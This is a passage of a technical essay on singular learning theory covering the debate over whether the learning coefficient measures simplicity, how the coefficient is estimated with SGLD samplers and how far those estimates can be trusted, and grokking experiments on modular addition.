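If the true function is x⁴, the best setting is a = 0, b = 0. Near this setting, the error in the constant is a and the error in the coefficient of x⁴ is −b². If x⁴ takes at least two values in the data, the loss behaves like a² + b⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If the true function is the constant 1, the best settings are a = 1 with b = 1 or b = −1. If b = 1 + u, then 1 − b² = −2u − u², which is close to −2u for small u. The loss near this point behaves like (a − 1)² + 4u², so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The same holds near b = −1.

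In the model f(x) = a + (1 − b²)·x⁴, the function x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than the constant function, although it is more complicated. Under the λ/n law, a Bayesian learner with this model needs about a third more examples to learn the constant than to learn x⁴ equally well. Swapping the constant term and the coefficient of x⁴, so that f(x) = (1 − b²) + a·x⁴, reverses the order of the two learning coefficients.

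But these two values of λ belong to different true functions. On the point (1, 1), which both functions fit, the loss is (a − b²)². Changing a alters a − b² at a constant rate, so every solution again has λ = 1/2. To make λ differ between two functions that fit the same data takes another construction. Let the training inputs be −1 and 1, let the right answer always be 1, and let the model have a single parameter b:

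f(x) = b + (1 − b)x⁴ + b²(1 − b)

The model predicts 1 + b²(1 − b) on both inputs, so the loss is b⁴(1 − b)². The loss is zero at b = 0, where the function is x⁴ and λ = 1/4, and at b = 1, where the function is the constant 1 and λ = 1/2. If the prior is positive at both points, the posterior odds of x⁴ against the constant function grow in proportion to n^(1/4).

Now exchange the first two coefficients:

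g(x) = (1 − b) + b·x⁴ + b²(1 − b)

For every b, this model makes the same predictions on the training inputs as the first model, so the two have the same loss function. But b = 0 now gives the constant and b = 1 gives x⁴. Neither λ nor any other measurement of the loss on these inputs can distinguish the two models. Held-out examples from the same source cannot either, because the models differ only on other inputs. At x = 2, the setting with the lower λ predicts 16 in the first model and 1 in the second.

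Carroll's introduction has a worked example of the same kind, a one-parameter loss with two equally good minima, one flatter than the other. Carroll calls the flatter minimum the simpler model. "Simpler" can only mean "lower λ" there, because the example does not specify what either minimum computes.

These models are artificial, although a similar reversal also occurs in a trained network.

### Murfet's reply: complexity relative to a model

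In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet answered that Skalse was measuring a different kind of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model. Murfet agreed that someone could build a machine in which refinement takes more information near a simple function than near a complicated one. Skalse replied that his example was meant to show this.

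λ is still a description length of a kind. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) considers a sender who transmits n examples by first describing a parameter setting and then encoding the data with it. To leading order, describing the setting costs λ log n, the same penalty as in the free energy. This code assumes that the receiver already has the model. In the one-parameter example, the receiver knows the formula for f, including the x⁴ written into it, and that is how x⁴ can be cheap.

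*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Murfet and colleagues, 2021) treats the codes of Turing machines, which are idealised computers, as points in a continuous parameter space, and sketches how a program's length is related to λ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms that make identical predictions can have different geometry, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other.

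Error correction can lower the learning coefficient λ without shortening the program. Suppose a program reads one symbol of its code once and gives a wrong output if it misreads the symbol, which happens with probability ε. If the loss is quadratic in the probability of a wrong output, it grows like ε², and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. A program that reads the symbol three times and takes the majority is wrong with probability about 3ε², so its loss grows like ε⁴ and the symbol contributes only 1/4. The symbol adds the same amount to program length in both cases, so a low λ can reflect robustness to errors as well as brevity.

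Skalse also wrote that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected in a comment that λ depends on both. Lau and colleagues' formal definition supports him, because it defines λ for a given model, true distribution and prior. The two small models above also show this dependence, since exchanging their coefficients changes the λ of each function. Skalse's claim holds only in the sense that the theorems do not specify which maps give simple functions a low λ.

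### What Murfet conceded

Murfet then wrote that the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, provided that the theory's large-n limit applies in practice and that Bayesian error can be used in place of test error. But he thought it "doesn't supply any deep reason" why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on the data people care about.

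An answer would have to use some fact about neural networks, and few results were available in 2023. Murfet listed values of λ for networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Miki Aoyagi showing that λ stays bounded in deep linear networks however many layers they have. He also said that nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". He thought the theory reduces the second question to why networks on such data have a low loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation, the quantities in the formula for the Gibbs error.

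Skalse replied that he could not have described his criticism better himself, and later added a note to the post pointing readers to Murfet's comment. He agreed that the reduction was not trivial, but found the first question less mysterious than Murfet did. His reason was that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would spread its belief over all computable models and so would always be "overparametrised".

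Murfet had met people who believed the theory had settled the second question, and he also conceded that proponents' introductory posts had not done enough to prevent this. At the time, he thought the theory was valuable for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training, and that this work might eventually lead back to generalisation.

Carroll defended his title as ambiguous and pointed to the text, where he refers to the capacity to generalise. There he follows "This is why neural networks can generalise well!" with "...sort of", because gradient descent may not find the regions that a Bayesian learner favours. He also called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably correlated in practice, citing a small network whose posterior gives more weight to a solution with one active unit than to a solution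 with two. Skalse agreed that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and wrote that his point was only that the mathematics does not establish this.

There are reasons to expect simpler functions to have lower coefficients. One commenter described a network with four hidden units learning a function that needs only three. The spare unit can be switched off in several ways, each of which leaves some parameters free to vary. The smallest case is a network with one unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). If the true function is zero, the loss behaves like a²b² near the origin, and λ = 1/2. If the true function is tanh(x), both parameters matter and λ = 1. The function that needs no unit has the lower coefficient, in line with what Murfet and colleagues found in small networks. In such networks λ rises with the number of units the function needs, so it is a guide to simplicity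 if simple functions are those that need few units.

### The rival account

Skalse proposes that the parameter-function map explains generalisation. On his account, a parameter setting drawn at random computes the function f with a probability of very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. Gradient descent then behaves approximately like a random draw from the settings that fit the training data. Together these claims imply that a trained network will probably compute a simple function. He supports this focus on the map by noting that changing the architecture often alters generalisation a great deal, while changing the optimiser usually alters it little.

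In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a yes or no. They estimated the prior over functions that an architecture defines, and varied it by moving the networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime. They combined the prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and accurately predicted what networks learned by gradient descent. In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) derives an exponential bias towards simple functions from the repeated application of logical rules in a fully connected architecture.

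The rival account has a gap similar to the one Skalse found in singular learning theory. A commenter pointed out that the estimate 2^(−K(f)) is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound that holds for any map with a short description. The bound limits the weight of complicated functions, but a simple function's weight can be far below it. Skalse's polynomial model has a short description, yet it gives the constant 1 about a seventeenth of the weight of x⁴. So the bound does not explain why neural networks give most simple functions close to the maximum weight it allows while other models do not. Skalse's evidence that networks do so is experimental, as is the evidence that low λ is associated with simplicity.

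### What remains in dispute

Skalse argued that once one assumes that the map from parameters to functions favours simple functions, λ adds nothing to the explanation. *My impression of singular learning theory* makes a related case using a version of the theory in which parameters take finitely many values. In that version, a function's complexity is the negative logarithm of the share of parameter settings that compute it. The essay asks what λ adds to this measure, and notes that networks still work when engineers store the parameters at lower precision, although the definition of λ depends on ever finer differences.

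Both sides describe the volume V(ε) of nearly optimal settings. When m = 1, the negative logarithm of V(ε) is λ log(1/ε) − log c. Skalse's account concerns this whole quantity at a realistic tolerance ε, while λ measures only how fast it grows as ε shrinks. Murfet regards that rate as the interesting part and stressed to Skalse that a region's total volume enters the free energy only through the constant term. But the constant can matter when data is limited. At n = 10,000, a 17-fold difference in volume changes the free energy as much as a difference of 0.31 in λ. Murfet told Filan in the AXRP interview that the constant term was "not insignificant" in his group's toy-model experiments.

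Skalse also doubted that the most singular points dominate the posterior at realistic sample sizes. They can come to dominate slowly, as with the loss w₁²w₂². Its λ is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, and the origin is more singular only because its multiplicity is higher. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, about 18% of the area with loss below ε = 10⁻⁴ is within 0.1 of zero in both parameters. That share reaches 81% only at ε = 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to about 10²⁰ examples. Murfet considers the validity of the large-n formulas an empirical question and reports that the free-energy formula worked surprisingly well at low n in small models.

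Vaintrob disagreed on different grounds. He compared a learner to a photon, which takes a locally fastest route whether or not anyone would call that route simple. He argued that predictions from λ are relative to the loss landscape but still informative about what a machine will learn. Skalse denied that one can infer generalisation from the landscape without assumptions about the map. The pair of one-parameter models supports Skalse's claim for unfamiliar inputs, since the two models have identical landscapes but make different predictions at x = 2. The pair does not refute Vaintrob's claim about learning, because in both models λ correctly predicts which value of b a Bayesian learner will favour.

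Murfet made a similarly limited claim when Filan raised Skalse's criticism in May 2024. He said that a researcher who can estimate λ for two known solutions can predict which one a Bayesian learner will favour, then test whether gradient descent favours the same one. He trusted such predictions most when the solutions are close together in parameter space, as when a network can take either of two next steps in training. In the toy model, gradient descent did seem to favour the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. To use λ in this way, a researcher has to find out separately what each solution computes.

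## How the coefficient is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

Every value of λ reported for a large network comes from random sampling. Lau and colleagues devised the standard method, which perturbs the parameters of a trained network, favours perturbations that keep the loss low, and measures how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled settings − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

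where Lₙ is the training loss on n examples and w* is the trained setting. A smaller β lets the samples scatter more widely.

The volume law explains why this average gives an exponent. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the density of settings at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights each setting by exp(−nβε), so the sampled excess losses have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

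That argument leaves out the difference between training loss and population loss. Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimator is still right on average for large n if β is 1/log n or a constant multiple of it. The error on a single dataset shrinks slowly, in proportion to √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 1.3 for λ = 50 and a million examples.

The theorem restricts the samples to a small region around w*. The boundary of that region is hard to enforce in a large network, so Lau and colleagues replace it with a force that pulls the samples back towards w*. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the coefficient stays the same under suitable conditions.

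### The sampling procedure

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a small batch of examples, compute the gradient of their average loss, and move the parameters downhill by ε/2 · nβ times the gradient.
2. Move the parameters back towards w* by ε/2 · γ times their distance from it.
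3. Add an independent normal random number with variance ε to each parameter.
4. Record the loss on a batch.

The researcher chooses the step size ε and the strength γ of the pull. The researcher then discards the first part of the run, called the burn-in, because the samples have not yet spread out, and puts the average of the later losses into the formula.

In a model with one parameter and loss w²/2, w* is 0 and the true coefficient is 1/2. With n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and nβ is 144.8. If ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and the sampler is at w = 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 and the downhill move is (ε/2) × nβ × 0.1 = 0.0005 × 14.48 = 0.00724. The pull towards w* adds another 0.00005 in the same direction. If the random number is 0.02, the new setting is 0.1127 and its loss is 0.0064.

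Over a long run, the average loss settles at 0.00356. Multiplying by 144.8 gives an estimate of 0.515. For this simple loss one can work out the long-run estimate exactly for other settings, assuming the full gradient in place of a batch gradient:

| Step size ε | Pull γ | Long-run estimate (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.515 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.781 |
| 0.03 | 1 | diverges |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.315 |

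Large steps overshoot the minimum and inflate the estimate until the sampler becomes unstable. A strong pull keeps the samples so close to w* that the loss hardly rises. If the loss has curvature (second derivative) s in some direction, a long run with small steps gives that direction a contribution of

½ · nβs/(nβs + γ)

The correct contribution is ½ for any positive s, but the formula comes close to ½ only when s is well above γ/(nβ). Flatter directions contribute very little.

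If the steps are very small, the samples need many of them to spread out, so a short run underestimates the coefficient. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the run until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. In their main experiments, they discard the first 90% of each run. To choose the step size, they compute how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed moves, and aim for 90 to 95%. In their guide, they recommend increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, which must be a mistake, since larger steps cause more numerical error.

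Estimates can also be negative, although λ itself is never negative. This happens when w* is not a minimum or when the sampler reaches a region with lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull towards w* can prevent it, but each can also stop the sampler from exploring the neighbourhood properly.

### Calibration on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator, because Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across this range, whether the sampler started from a known solution or from one found by gradient descent.

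Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient of the whole model, but Lau and colleagues sampled around randomly chosen solutions, whose local coefficients could have been higher. The formula therefore gave them only a lower bound to compare their estimates with. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose exact local coefficients they could calculate. They could do this in networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 parameters for more typical ones.

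Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a large share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. In the smaller networks, SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter were more reliable in the larger networks, and more often ranked solutions in the right order. In the smaller networks, however, both systematically overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why.

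One reason given for preferring RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD to plain SGLD is that its failures are easy to spot. When the step size is too large, its estimates rise far above the theoretical maximum of d/2. In a small language model, where no exact value is known, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values with no warning sign.

No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. Existing convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails whenever the network has more than one layer.

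Success on linear networks may also not carry over to other architectures, because linear networks do not test a sampler on every kind of degeneracy. In a linear network, the local coefficient is always half the codimension of the set of best solutions (the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the first section is zero on two lines in a plane, so half the codimension is 1/2, but its coefficient at the origin is 1/4.

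### Nonlinear networks with known coefficients

Exact values for nonlinear networks would make a better test, but few are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. An earlier bound covered only the smooth points of the set of solutions and in some cases was far above the known coefficient. The new one covers a class of singular points and equals the known values when the network has a single input.

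With two or more inputs, the bound can still be loose. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, where the true function is zero, Kurumadani's formula gives an upper bound of 2 on the learning coefficient at the origin, while Aoyagi's exact formula gives 3/2. An estimate of 1.9 would satisfy the bound and still be more than a quarter too high.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives a formula for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the predicted coefficient is ½K(3p − 1). In experiments, the final estimates rose linearly with both p and K, as predicted. A linear trend does not confirm the size of the coefficient, and the formula cannot be exact for the paper's main example, where p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formula gives 80,896, which would require the data to distinguish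 twice that many independent directions, or 161,792. But the task has 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the data can distinguish at most 148,877.

### Estimates that come out too low

Polynomials provide another test of the estimates, because their learning coefficient, λ, is easy to calculate. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable numbers and is a regular model, so λ = (d + 1)/2, or roughly d/2. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials with degrees from 1 to 1,000, using 500 examples for each. The estimates of λ were below d/2, and lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest interval.

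Lakkapragada's explanation is that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular, since different polynomials can then agree on all allowed inputs. This cannot be right for an interval, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.

A more likely explanation is that many directions are too flat for the sampler to detect. For example, when inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ is never more than 0.001, so changing its coefficient hardly changes the predictions. With n = 500, β = 1/log n and the study's setting of γ = 1, varying this coefficient alone contributes about 0.000004 to the estimate instead of 0.5. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, it contributes 0.44. This fits the finding that narrower intervals give lower estimates.

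The number of examples also affects the estimates. A squared loss on 500 examples can curve in at most 500 directions, so the coefficient of the training loss is at most 250, whereas the population value at degree 1,000 is 500.5. Short runs may have lowered the estimates further.

Because of the nearly flat directions Vaintrob points out, a low estimate may describe learning from 500 examples better than the true coefficient does. But the estimate depends on γ, which the researcher chooses, as well as on the model and the data.

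Lakkapragada also tested linear networks that multiply a 100-by-r matrix by an r-by-100 matrix. The theoretical learning coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its terms, 87.3r and −0.429r², were 13% and 14% too small in magnitude.

### Which comparisons are valid

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, because nobody knows the true values. They recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, for example the same architecture and data with one training setting varied. In their own such comparisons, they chose the sampler settings in a trial run and then kept them fixed. They removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative values.

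Fixed settings make a comparison fairer, but it can still be unfair. Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the true coefficient the same but can change the estimate. Suppose a direction has nβs = γ, so it contributes 0.25 to the estimate. If such a rescaling shrinks the relevant weights to a third of their size, the curvature becomes nine times as large and the contribution rises to 0.45. Two networks that differ mainly in the size of their weights could therefore get different estimates.

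Lau and colleagues tested rescaling in a small ReLU network, varying the scale over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant, but only after they adjusted the sampler by hand to compensate for the known rescaling. Without that adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. In an ordinary trained network nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, which is another reason to use samplers that adapt their steps automatically.

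Comparisons between architectures are even riskier. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished trial on a wave-shaped function that compared a wide ReLU network, meant to memorise, with a linear model built from sine and cosine waves, meant to generalise. The memorising network had the lower estimate, but it also had many more redundant parameters, so the difference may reflect the design of the two models more than what they learned.

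One safeguard is to vary the sampler settings and check that the estimate stays the same. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses this method to choose settings. The check can detect an estimate that depends on an arbitrary choice of settings, but not one that is stable and wrong. Similarly, Lau and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters ten times and got very similar estimates, but a consistent bias would also have produced similar estimates.

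### Large language models

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, and an estimate needs many of them. In the ResNet18 experiments, one estimate took up to 3,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 123 passes through the 50,000 training images. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites the amount of compute required as a reason to measure local volume by another method.

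For large language models, researchers use much shorter runs and different settings. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports using nβ = 10, γ = 300 and only 100 steps for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ would be about 72,000.

These choices change what the estimate measures. A direction whose curvature equals γ/(nβ) counts for half its proper amount. This ratio is 30 for the Pythia settings and was about 0.000014 in Lau and colleagues' largest linear networks. With the Pythia settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.016, even after a long run. At the smaller of Chen and Murfet's two step sizes, 100 steps are also too few for the samples to spread out fully.

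When the pull is this strong, each direction contributes roughly nβs/(2γ), which is proportional to its curvature. The estimate then behaves like the sum of the second derivatives, a common measure of sharpness. Lau and colleagues note that replacing their sampling distribution with a simple bell curve would give such a measure. Estimates made with these settings can still reveal changes during training, but they are weak evidence about λ, which barely depends on steepness.

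Another difficulty is that a language model's parameters are rarely at an exact minimum of the population loss. Chen and Murfet address this by breaking the distribution of text down into patterns, which they call modes, and ordering them by strength. If the weakest patterns hardly affect the model's loss and gradients, removing them from the data hardly changes the estimate. A model might therefore be close to a minimum for the simplified data without being at one for real text. On their account, β sets how fine a detail the estimate can resolve.

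Their theorem requires the largest curvature to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 in the Pythia experiments. They found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers, and the one measurement they cite, for a small image classifier, was about 150. If the condition holds, the pull is stronger than the slope of the loss in every direction, so in the simple curved case each direction contributes less than 0.25. The estimate is therefore too low whenever the theorem guarantees that it is stable.

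### The landscape around a memorising network

Networks that memorise their training data pose a more basic problem, because the theory defines λ only at a minimum of the population loss, which is the expected loss on new data. A memorising network has almost no training loss but a high population loss, which small changes to its parameters can usually lower. When they can, the network is not at a minimum where λ is defined, and estimates of λ describe the landscape of the training loss instead.

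A small example shows the difference. A line f(x) = a + bx is fitted to the target y = x. The inputs 1 and −1 are equally likely, but the training data happen to contain only 1. The training loss is therefore (a + b − 1)², which is zero for both the correct function (a = 0, b = 1) and the constant function f(x) = 1 (a = 1, b = 0). Both solutions have a coefficient of 1/2 under this loss.

The population loss is a² + (b − 1)². Its only minimum is the correct function, where the coefficient is 1. At the constant function, the population loss is 2 and its gradient is not zero, so the coefficient is not defined. Running the estimator on the population loss from that point anyway, with nβ = 144.8 and γ = 1 as before, gives about −289, because the samples move towards the correct function.

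The training-loss coefficient becomes well defined if we treat the training set as the entire data source. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* does this for its memorising solution by assuming that the data are uniform over a finite set. But the λ/n law then predicts the error on new draws from that set, not on held-out examples. A lower training-loss coefficient may still accompany better test performance, but Watanabe's theorem does not imply it.

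The calibration on linear networks doesn't test this case either. Lau and colleagues used noiseless data and at least 100,000 examples, while the networks had at most 3,000 inputs. With that much data, only the correct linear function can fit every example, so a network with zero training loss also has zero population loss. The mismatch should also be small for language models trained on each text only once. It is largest for networks trained for many passes over a small dataset, as in most grokking experiments.

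## Experiments on grokking and modular arithmetic

Modular addition lets researchers watch one network move from a memorising solution to a generalising one. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after division by p. With p = 53, 30 + 40 gives 17, and the addition table has 53² = 2,809 entries. A typical experiment trains a network on 40% of them, or 1,123, and tests it on the other 1,686.

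Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network can fit all the training entries early, do badly on the held-out entries for a long time, and then quickly become almost perfect on them. They called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer trained on modular addition places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Angles wrap around after a full turn, as sums do in modular arithmetic, so the method also works for pairs that were not in the training data. The researchers suggest that memorising becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the complexity of the general rule stays the same.

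This makes the task a clean test of the claim that, at equal training loss, a lower λ goes with a lower test loss. The architecture and training data stay the same throughout a run, and the training loss is close to zero both before and after the network generalises. Small differences in training loss hardly matter, because with 1,123 examples a difference of 0.01 changes the free energy only as much as a difference of 1.6 in λ, and the reported differences in λ are in the hundreds.

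### How the estimate grows with p

The earliest of these experiments came from a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo p, for several primes p up to 53, and estimated the LLC of each trained network. The estimates, averaged over five runs, were almost exactly proportional to p, at about 8p.

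They had expected 4p, the smallest effective dimension with which this architecture can solve the task. They suggest the sampler was exploring solutions that use two copies of the circular method. However, they use "learning coefficient" for the effective dimension, which is 2λ in the usual notation. If their sampler returned λ, as the standard one does, they should have expected 2p, and the estimates were four times the expected value rather than twice. The linear growth is therefore better evidence for the theory than the size of the estimates.

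Networks trained for p = 53 had between four and seven circuits, yet their learning coefficient estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob point out that a count based on second derivatives would instead either be zero or grow with the number of circuits.

For comparison, the same kind of network was trained on a random table in which a∘b always equals b∘a but no other rule holds, so it had to memorise the entries. The estimates were close to 0.8p² plus a constant, where 0.8p² is the number of training entries (80% of the table). Since a∘b and b∘a have the same answer, the table has only about half that many independent facts, so the match may be partly luck.

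At p = 25, the two trends give learning coefficients of about 500 for memorising and 200 for generalising. Without the constant, the trends cross at p = 10, and memorising would have the lower coefficient below that point. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that memorising is simple when there is little to memorise.

The evidence for quadratic growth is limited to small tables. Panickssery and Vaintrob trust the memorising results only for p from 5 to 25, because their networks could not fit larger random tables well. Their results for modular addition start at p = 23, so the reliable ranges barely overlap. The memorising networks still had clearly higher estimates up to p = 40, but these no longer followed the quadratic curve closely.

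The comparison also involves two different tables. It shows that the estimate distinguishes a learnable rule from random answers, but it does not compare two solutions that fit the same data.

### Estimates during a training run

Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints during training on modular addition to compare solutions on the same data. They restricted the sampler to movements perpendicular to the gradient at each checkpoint so that it would not drift towards a lower loss. They reported that the estimates, which used only training data, correlated closely with the test loss.

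The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but a commenter on their post was not convinced that the LLC curve showed where generalisation began. The curve did start to rise more steeply, but the falling training loss might explain that.

In a short LessWrong forum post, van Wingerden repeated the experiment with a similar network and got a clearer result. The LLC estimated from training data closely followed the test loss throughout the run. He thought this was a good sign for applying the theory to ordinary training, but he also found it surprising because the λ/n law is not about training steps.

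Another commenter asked whether a simpler quantity, such as the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), would do as well as the LLC. Someone else tested this and found that the weight norm did. Van Wingerden then made his own plot and concluded that the two measure essentially the same thing in this setting. He added that they differ in more complex models. The person who had made the first plot was not surprised, since the training of such a small model contains little information and many quantities could track it.

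### A hundred runs of a quadratic network

The most detailed experiment is by Cullen and colleagues, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their networks have no bias terms and one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. In the main experiment, p is 53 and the hidden layer has K = 1,024 units. They trained this network from 100 random starting points with a squared loss and very weak weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

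On average, training loss fell quickly and training accuracy reached its maximum while validation accuracy, measured on held-out entries, stayed low. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The pattern was similar for other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decay strengths.

Cullen and colleagues also estimated sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. The trace and the LLC moved together until the end of the grokking phase, and both peaked before validation accuracy rose. Once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC continued to fall towards a plateau, but the trace began to rise. They interpret this as the network continuing to simplify while the loss becomes steeper in the directions that still matter.

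The sampler settings help explain both the agreement and the later divergence. With nβ = 30 and a pull of γ = 5, if the curvatures are well below 0.17, a long run gives an estimate of roughly three times the trace. A steeper direction's contribution levels off at ½.

If ten directions steepen from curvature 1 to 10 while a thousand others flatten from 0.01 to 0.001, the trace rises by 81 but the estimate falls by about 25. The divergence therefore fits Cullen and colleagues' interpretation and shows that the estimate is not merely a copy of the trace. As long as most directions are nearly flat, however, the two must largely agree, so their agreement during grokking is not independent confirmation.

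The height of the LLC curve means little on its own. Cullen and colleagues got estimates that differed by orders of magnitude for the same trained network when they varied only the sampler settings.

They also found that runs with larger learning rates had a lower peak LLC and less severe grokking. They measured severity by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that eventually reached 95% validation accuracy. They suggest that larger learning rates steer training away from regions with a high LLC, but stress that this is an interpretation. A larger learning rate may instead take the network along a similar path in fewer steps, which would also reduce the average gap.

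Larger learning rates help only up to a point. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the table for p = 127. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalising solutions, but a rate of 0.005 led to memorising ones.

### What the formulas predict

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, so one can check whether the theory predicts that λ falls when the network generalises.

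For the memorising solution, they assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values while the output weights fit the training data, so training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, give a theoretical reason why a network in this phase generalises poorly. Early in training, the network behaves much like a model with fixed features, and they prove that a broad class of such models must be trained on at least a constant fraction of the whole table to predict well.

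With frozen features, λ is half the number of output weights that the data can determine. Cullen and colleagues prove that λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, or about 2,783 and 27,136 in the main experiment. Under their assumptions, the upper value is exact. A unit's response to the pair (a, b) is the square of the sum of two weights, one for a and one for b. Linear combinations of such squares can produce any pattern on the 2,809 input pairs, so the 1,024 random units almost certainly supply 1,024 independent features.

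For the generalising solution, the formula is ½K(3p − 1), which gives the 80,896 from the previous section. It includes both the hidden and output weights, minus one redundant direction per unit.

At these values, the formulas therefore predict that λ rises to about three times its memorising value when the network generalises. The generalising value, however, assumes that all 1,024 units do different things. If some units are switched off or duplicate each other, Cullen and colleagues replace K with an effective width, the number of distinct active units. Each of these units then adds 79 to λ.

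| Solution (p = 53, K = 1,024) | λ from the formulas |
|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising, 1,024 distinct units | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 distinct units | 27,097 |
| Generalising, 35 distinct units | 2,765 |

The generalising solution's learning coefficient is below the top of the memorising range only if the effective width is at most 343, about a third of the units, and below the whole range only if the width is at most 35. The formulas do not determine the effective width, so we cannot conclude from them alone that the generalising solution has the lower coefficient. The evidence that the coefficient falls comes from the sampled estimates.

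Unlike the generalising formula, the memorising formula also leaves out the hidden weights, which are free to change in the real network. They probably have to change, because 1,024 frozen features cannot in general fit 1,123 training examples exactly. If the hidden weights are counted, the 1,123 training examples with 53 outputs each can determine about 59,500 directions in weight space, so the memorising value could reach about 29,700. The generalising solution would then need an effective width of at most 376 to have a lower coefficient.

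The same limit applies to the generalising solution when the sampler uses only training data, and it is far below 80,896.

### Wider networks have higher estimates

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final estimate of the local learning coefficient rose with network width, as their formula predicts. Doubling the width about doubled the estimate, but networks of every width eventually generalised, and the wider ones were no worse at the task.

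They conclude that a wide network is not a small network with spare units added. If it were, the effective width would stay the same and the estimate would level off. Under their formula, the proportional rise means the effective width is a roughly constant share of the total width. That share would have to be below about a third for λ to fall during grokking.

By contrast, Panickssery and Vaintrob found that LLC estimates were only slightly higher for their largest network than for their smallest, although it had more than three times as many parameters. The two experiments used different hidden units and sampler settings, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Either way, an estimated LLC can indicate how well a network generalises only when compared with estimates for networks of the same width.

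### Weight norm and other measures

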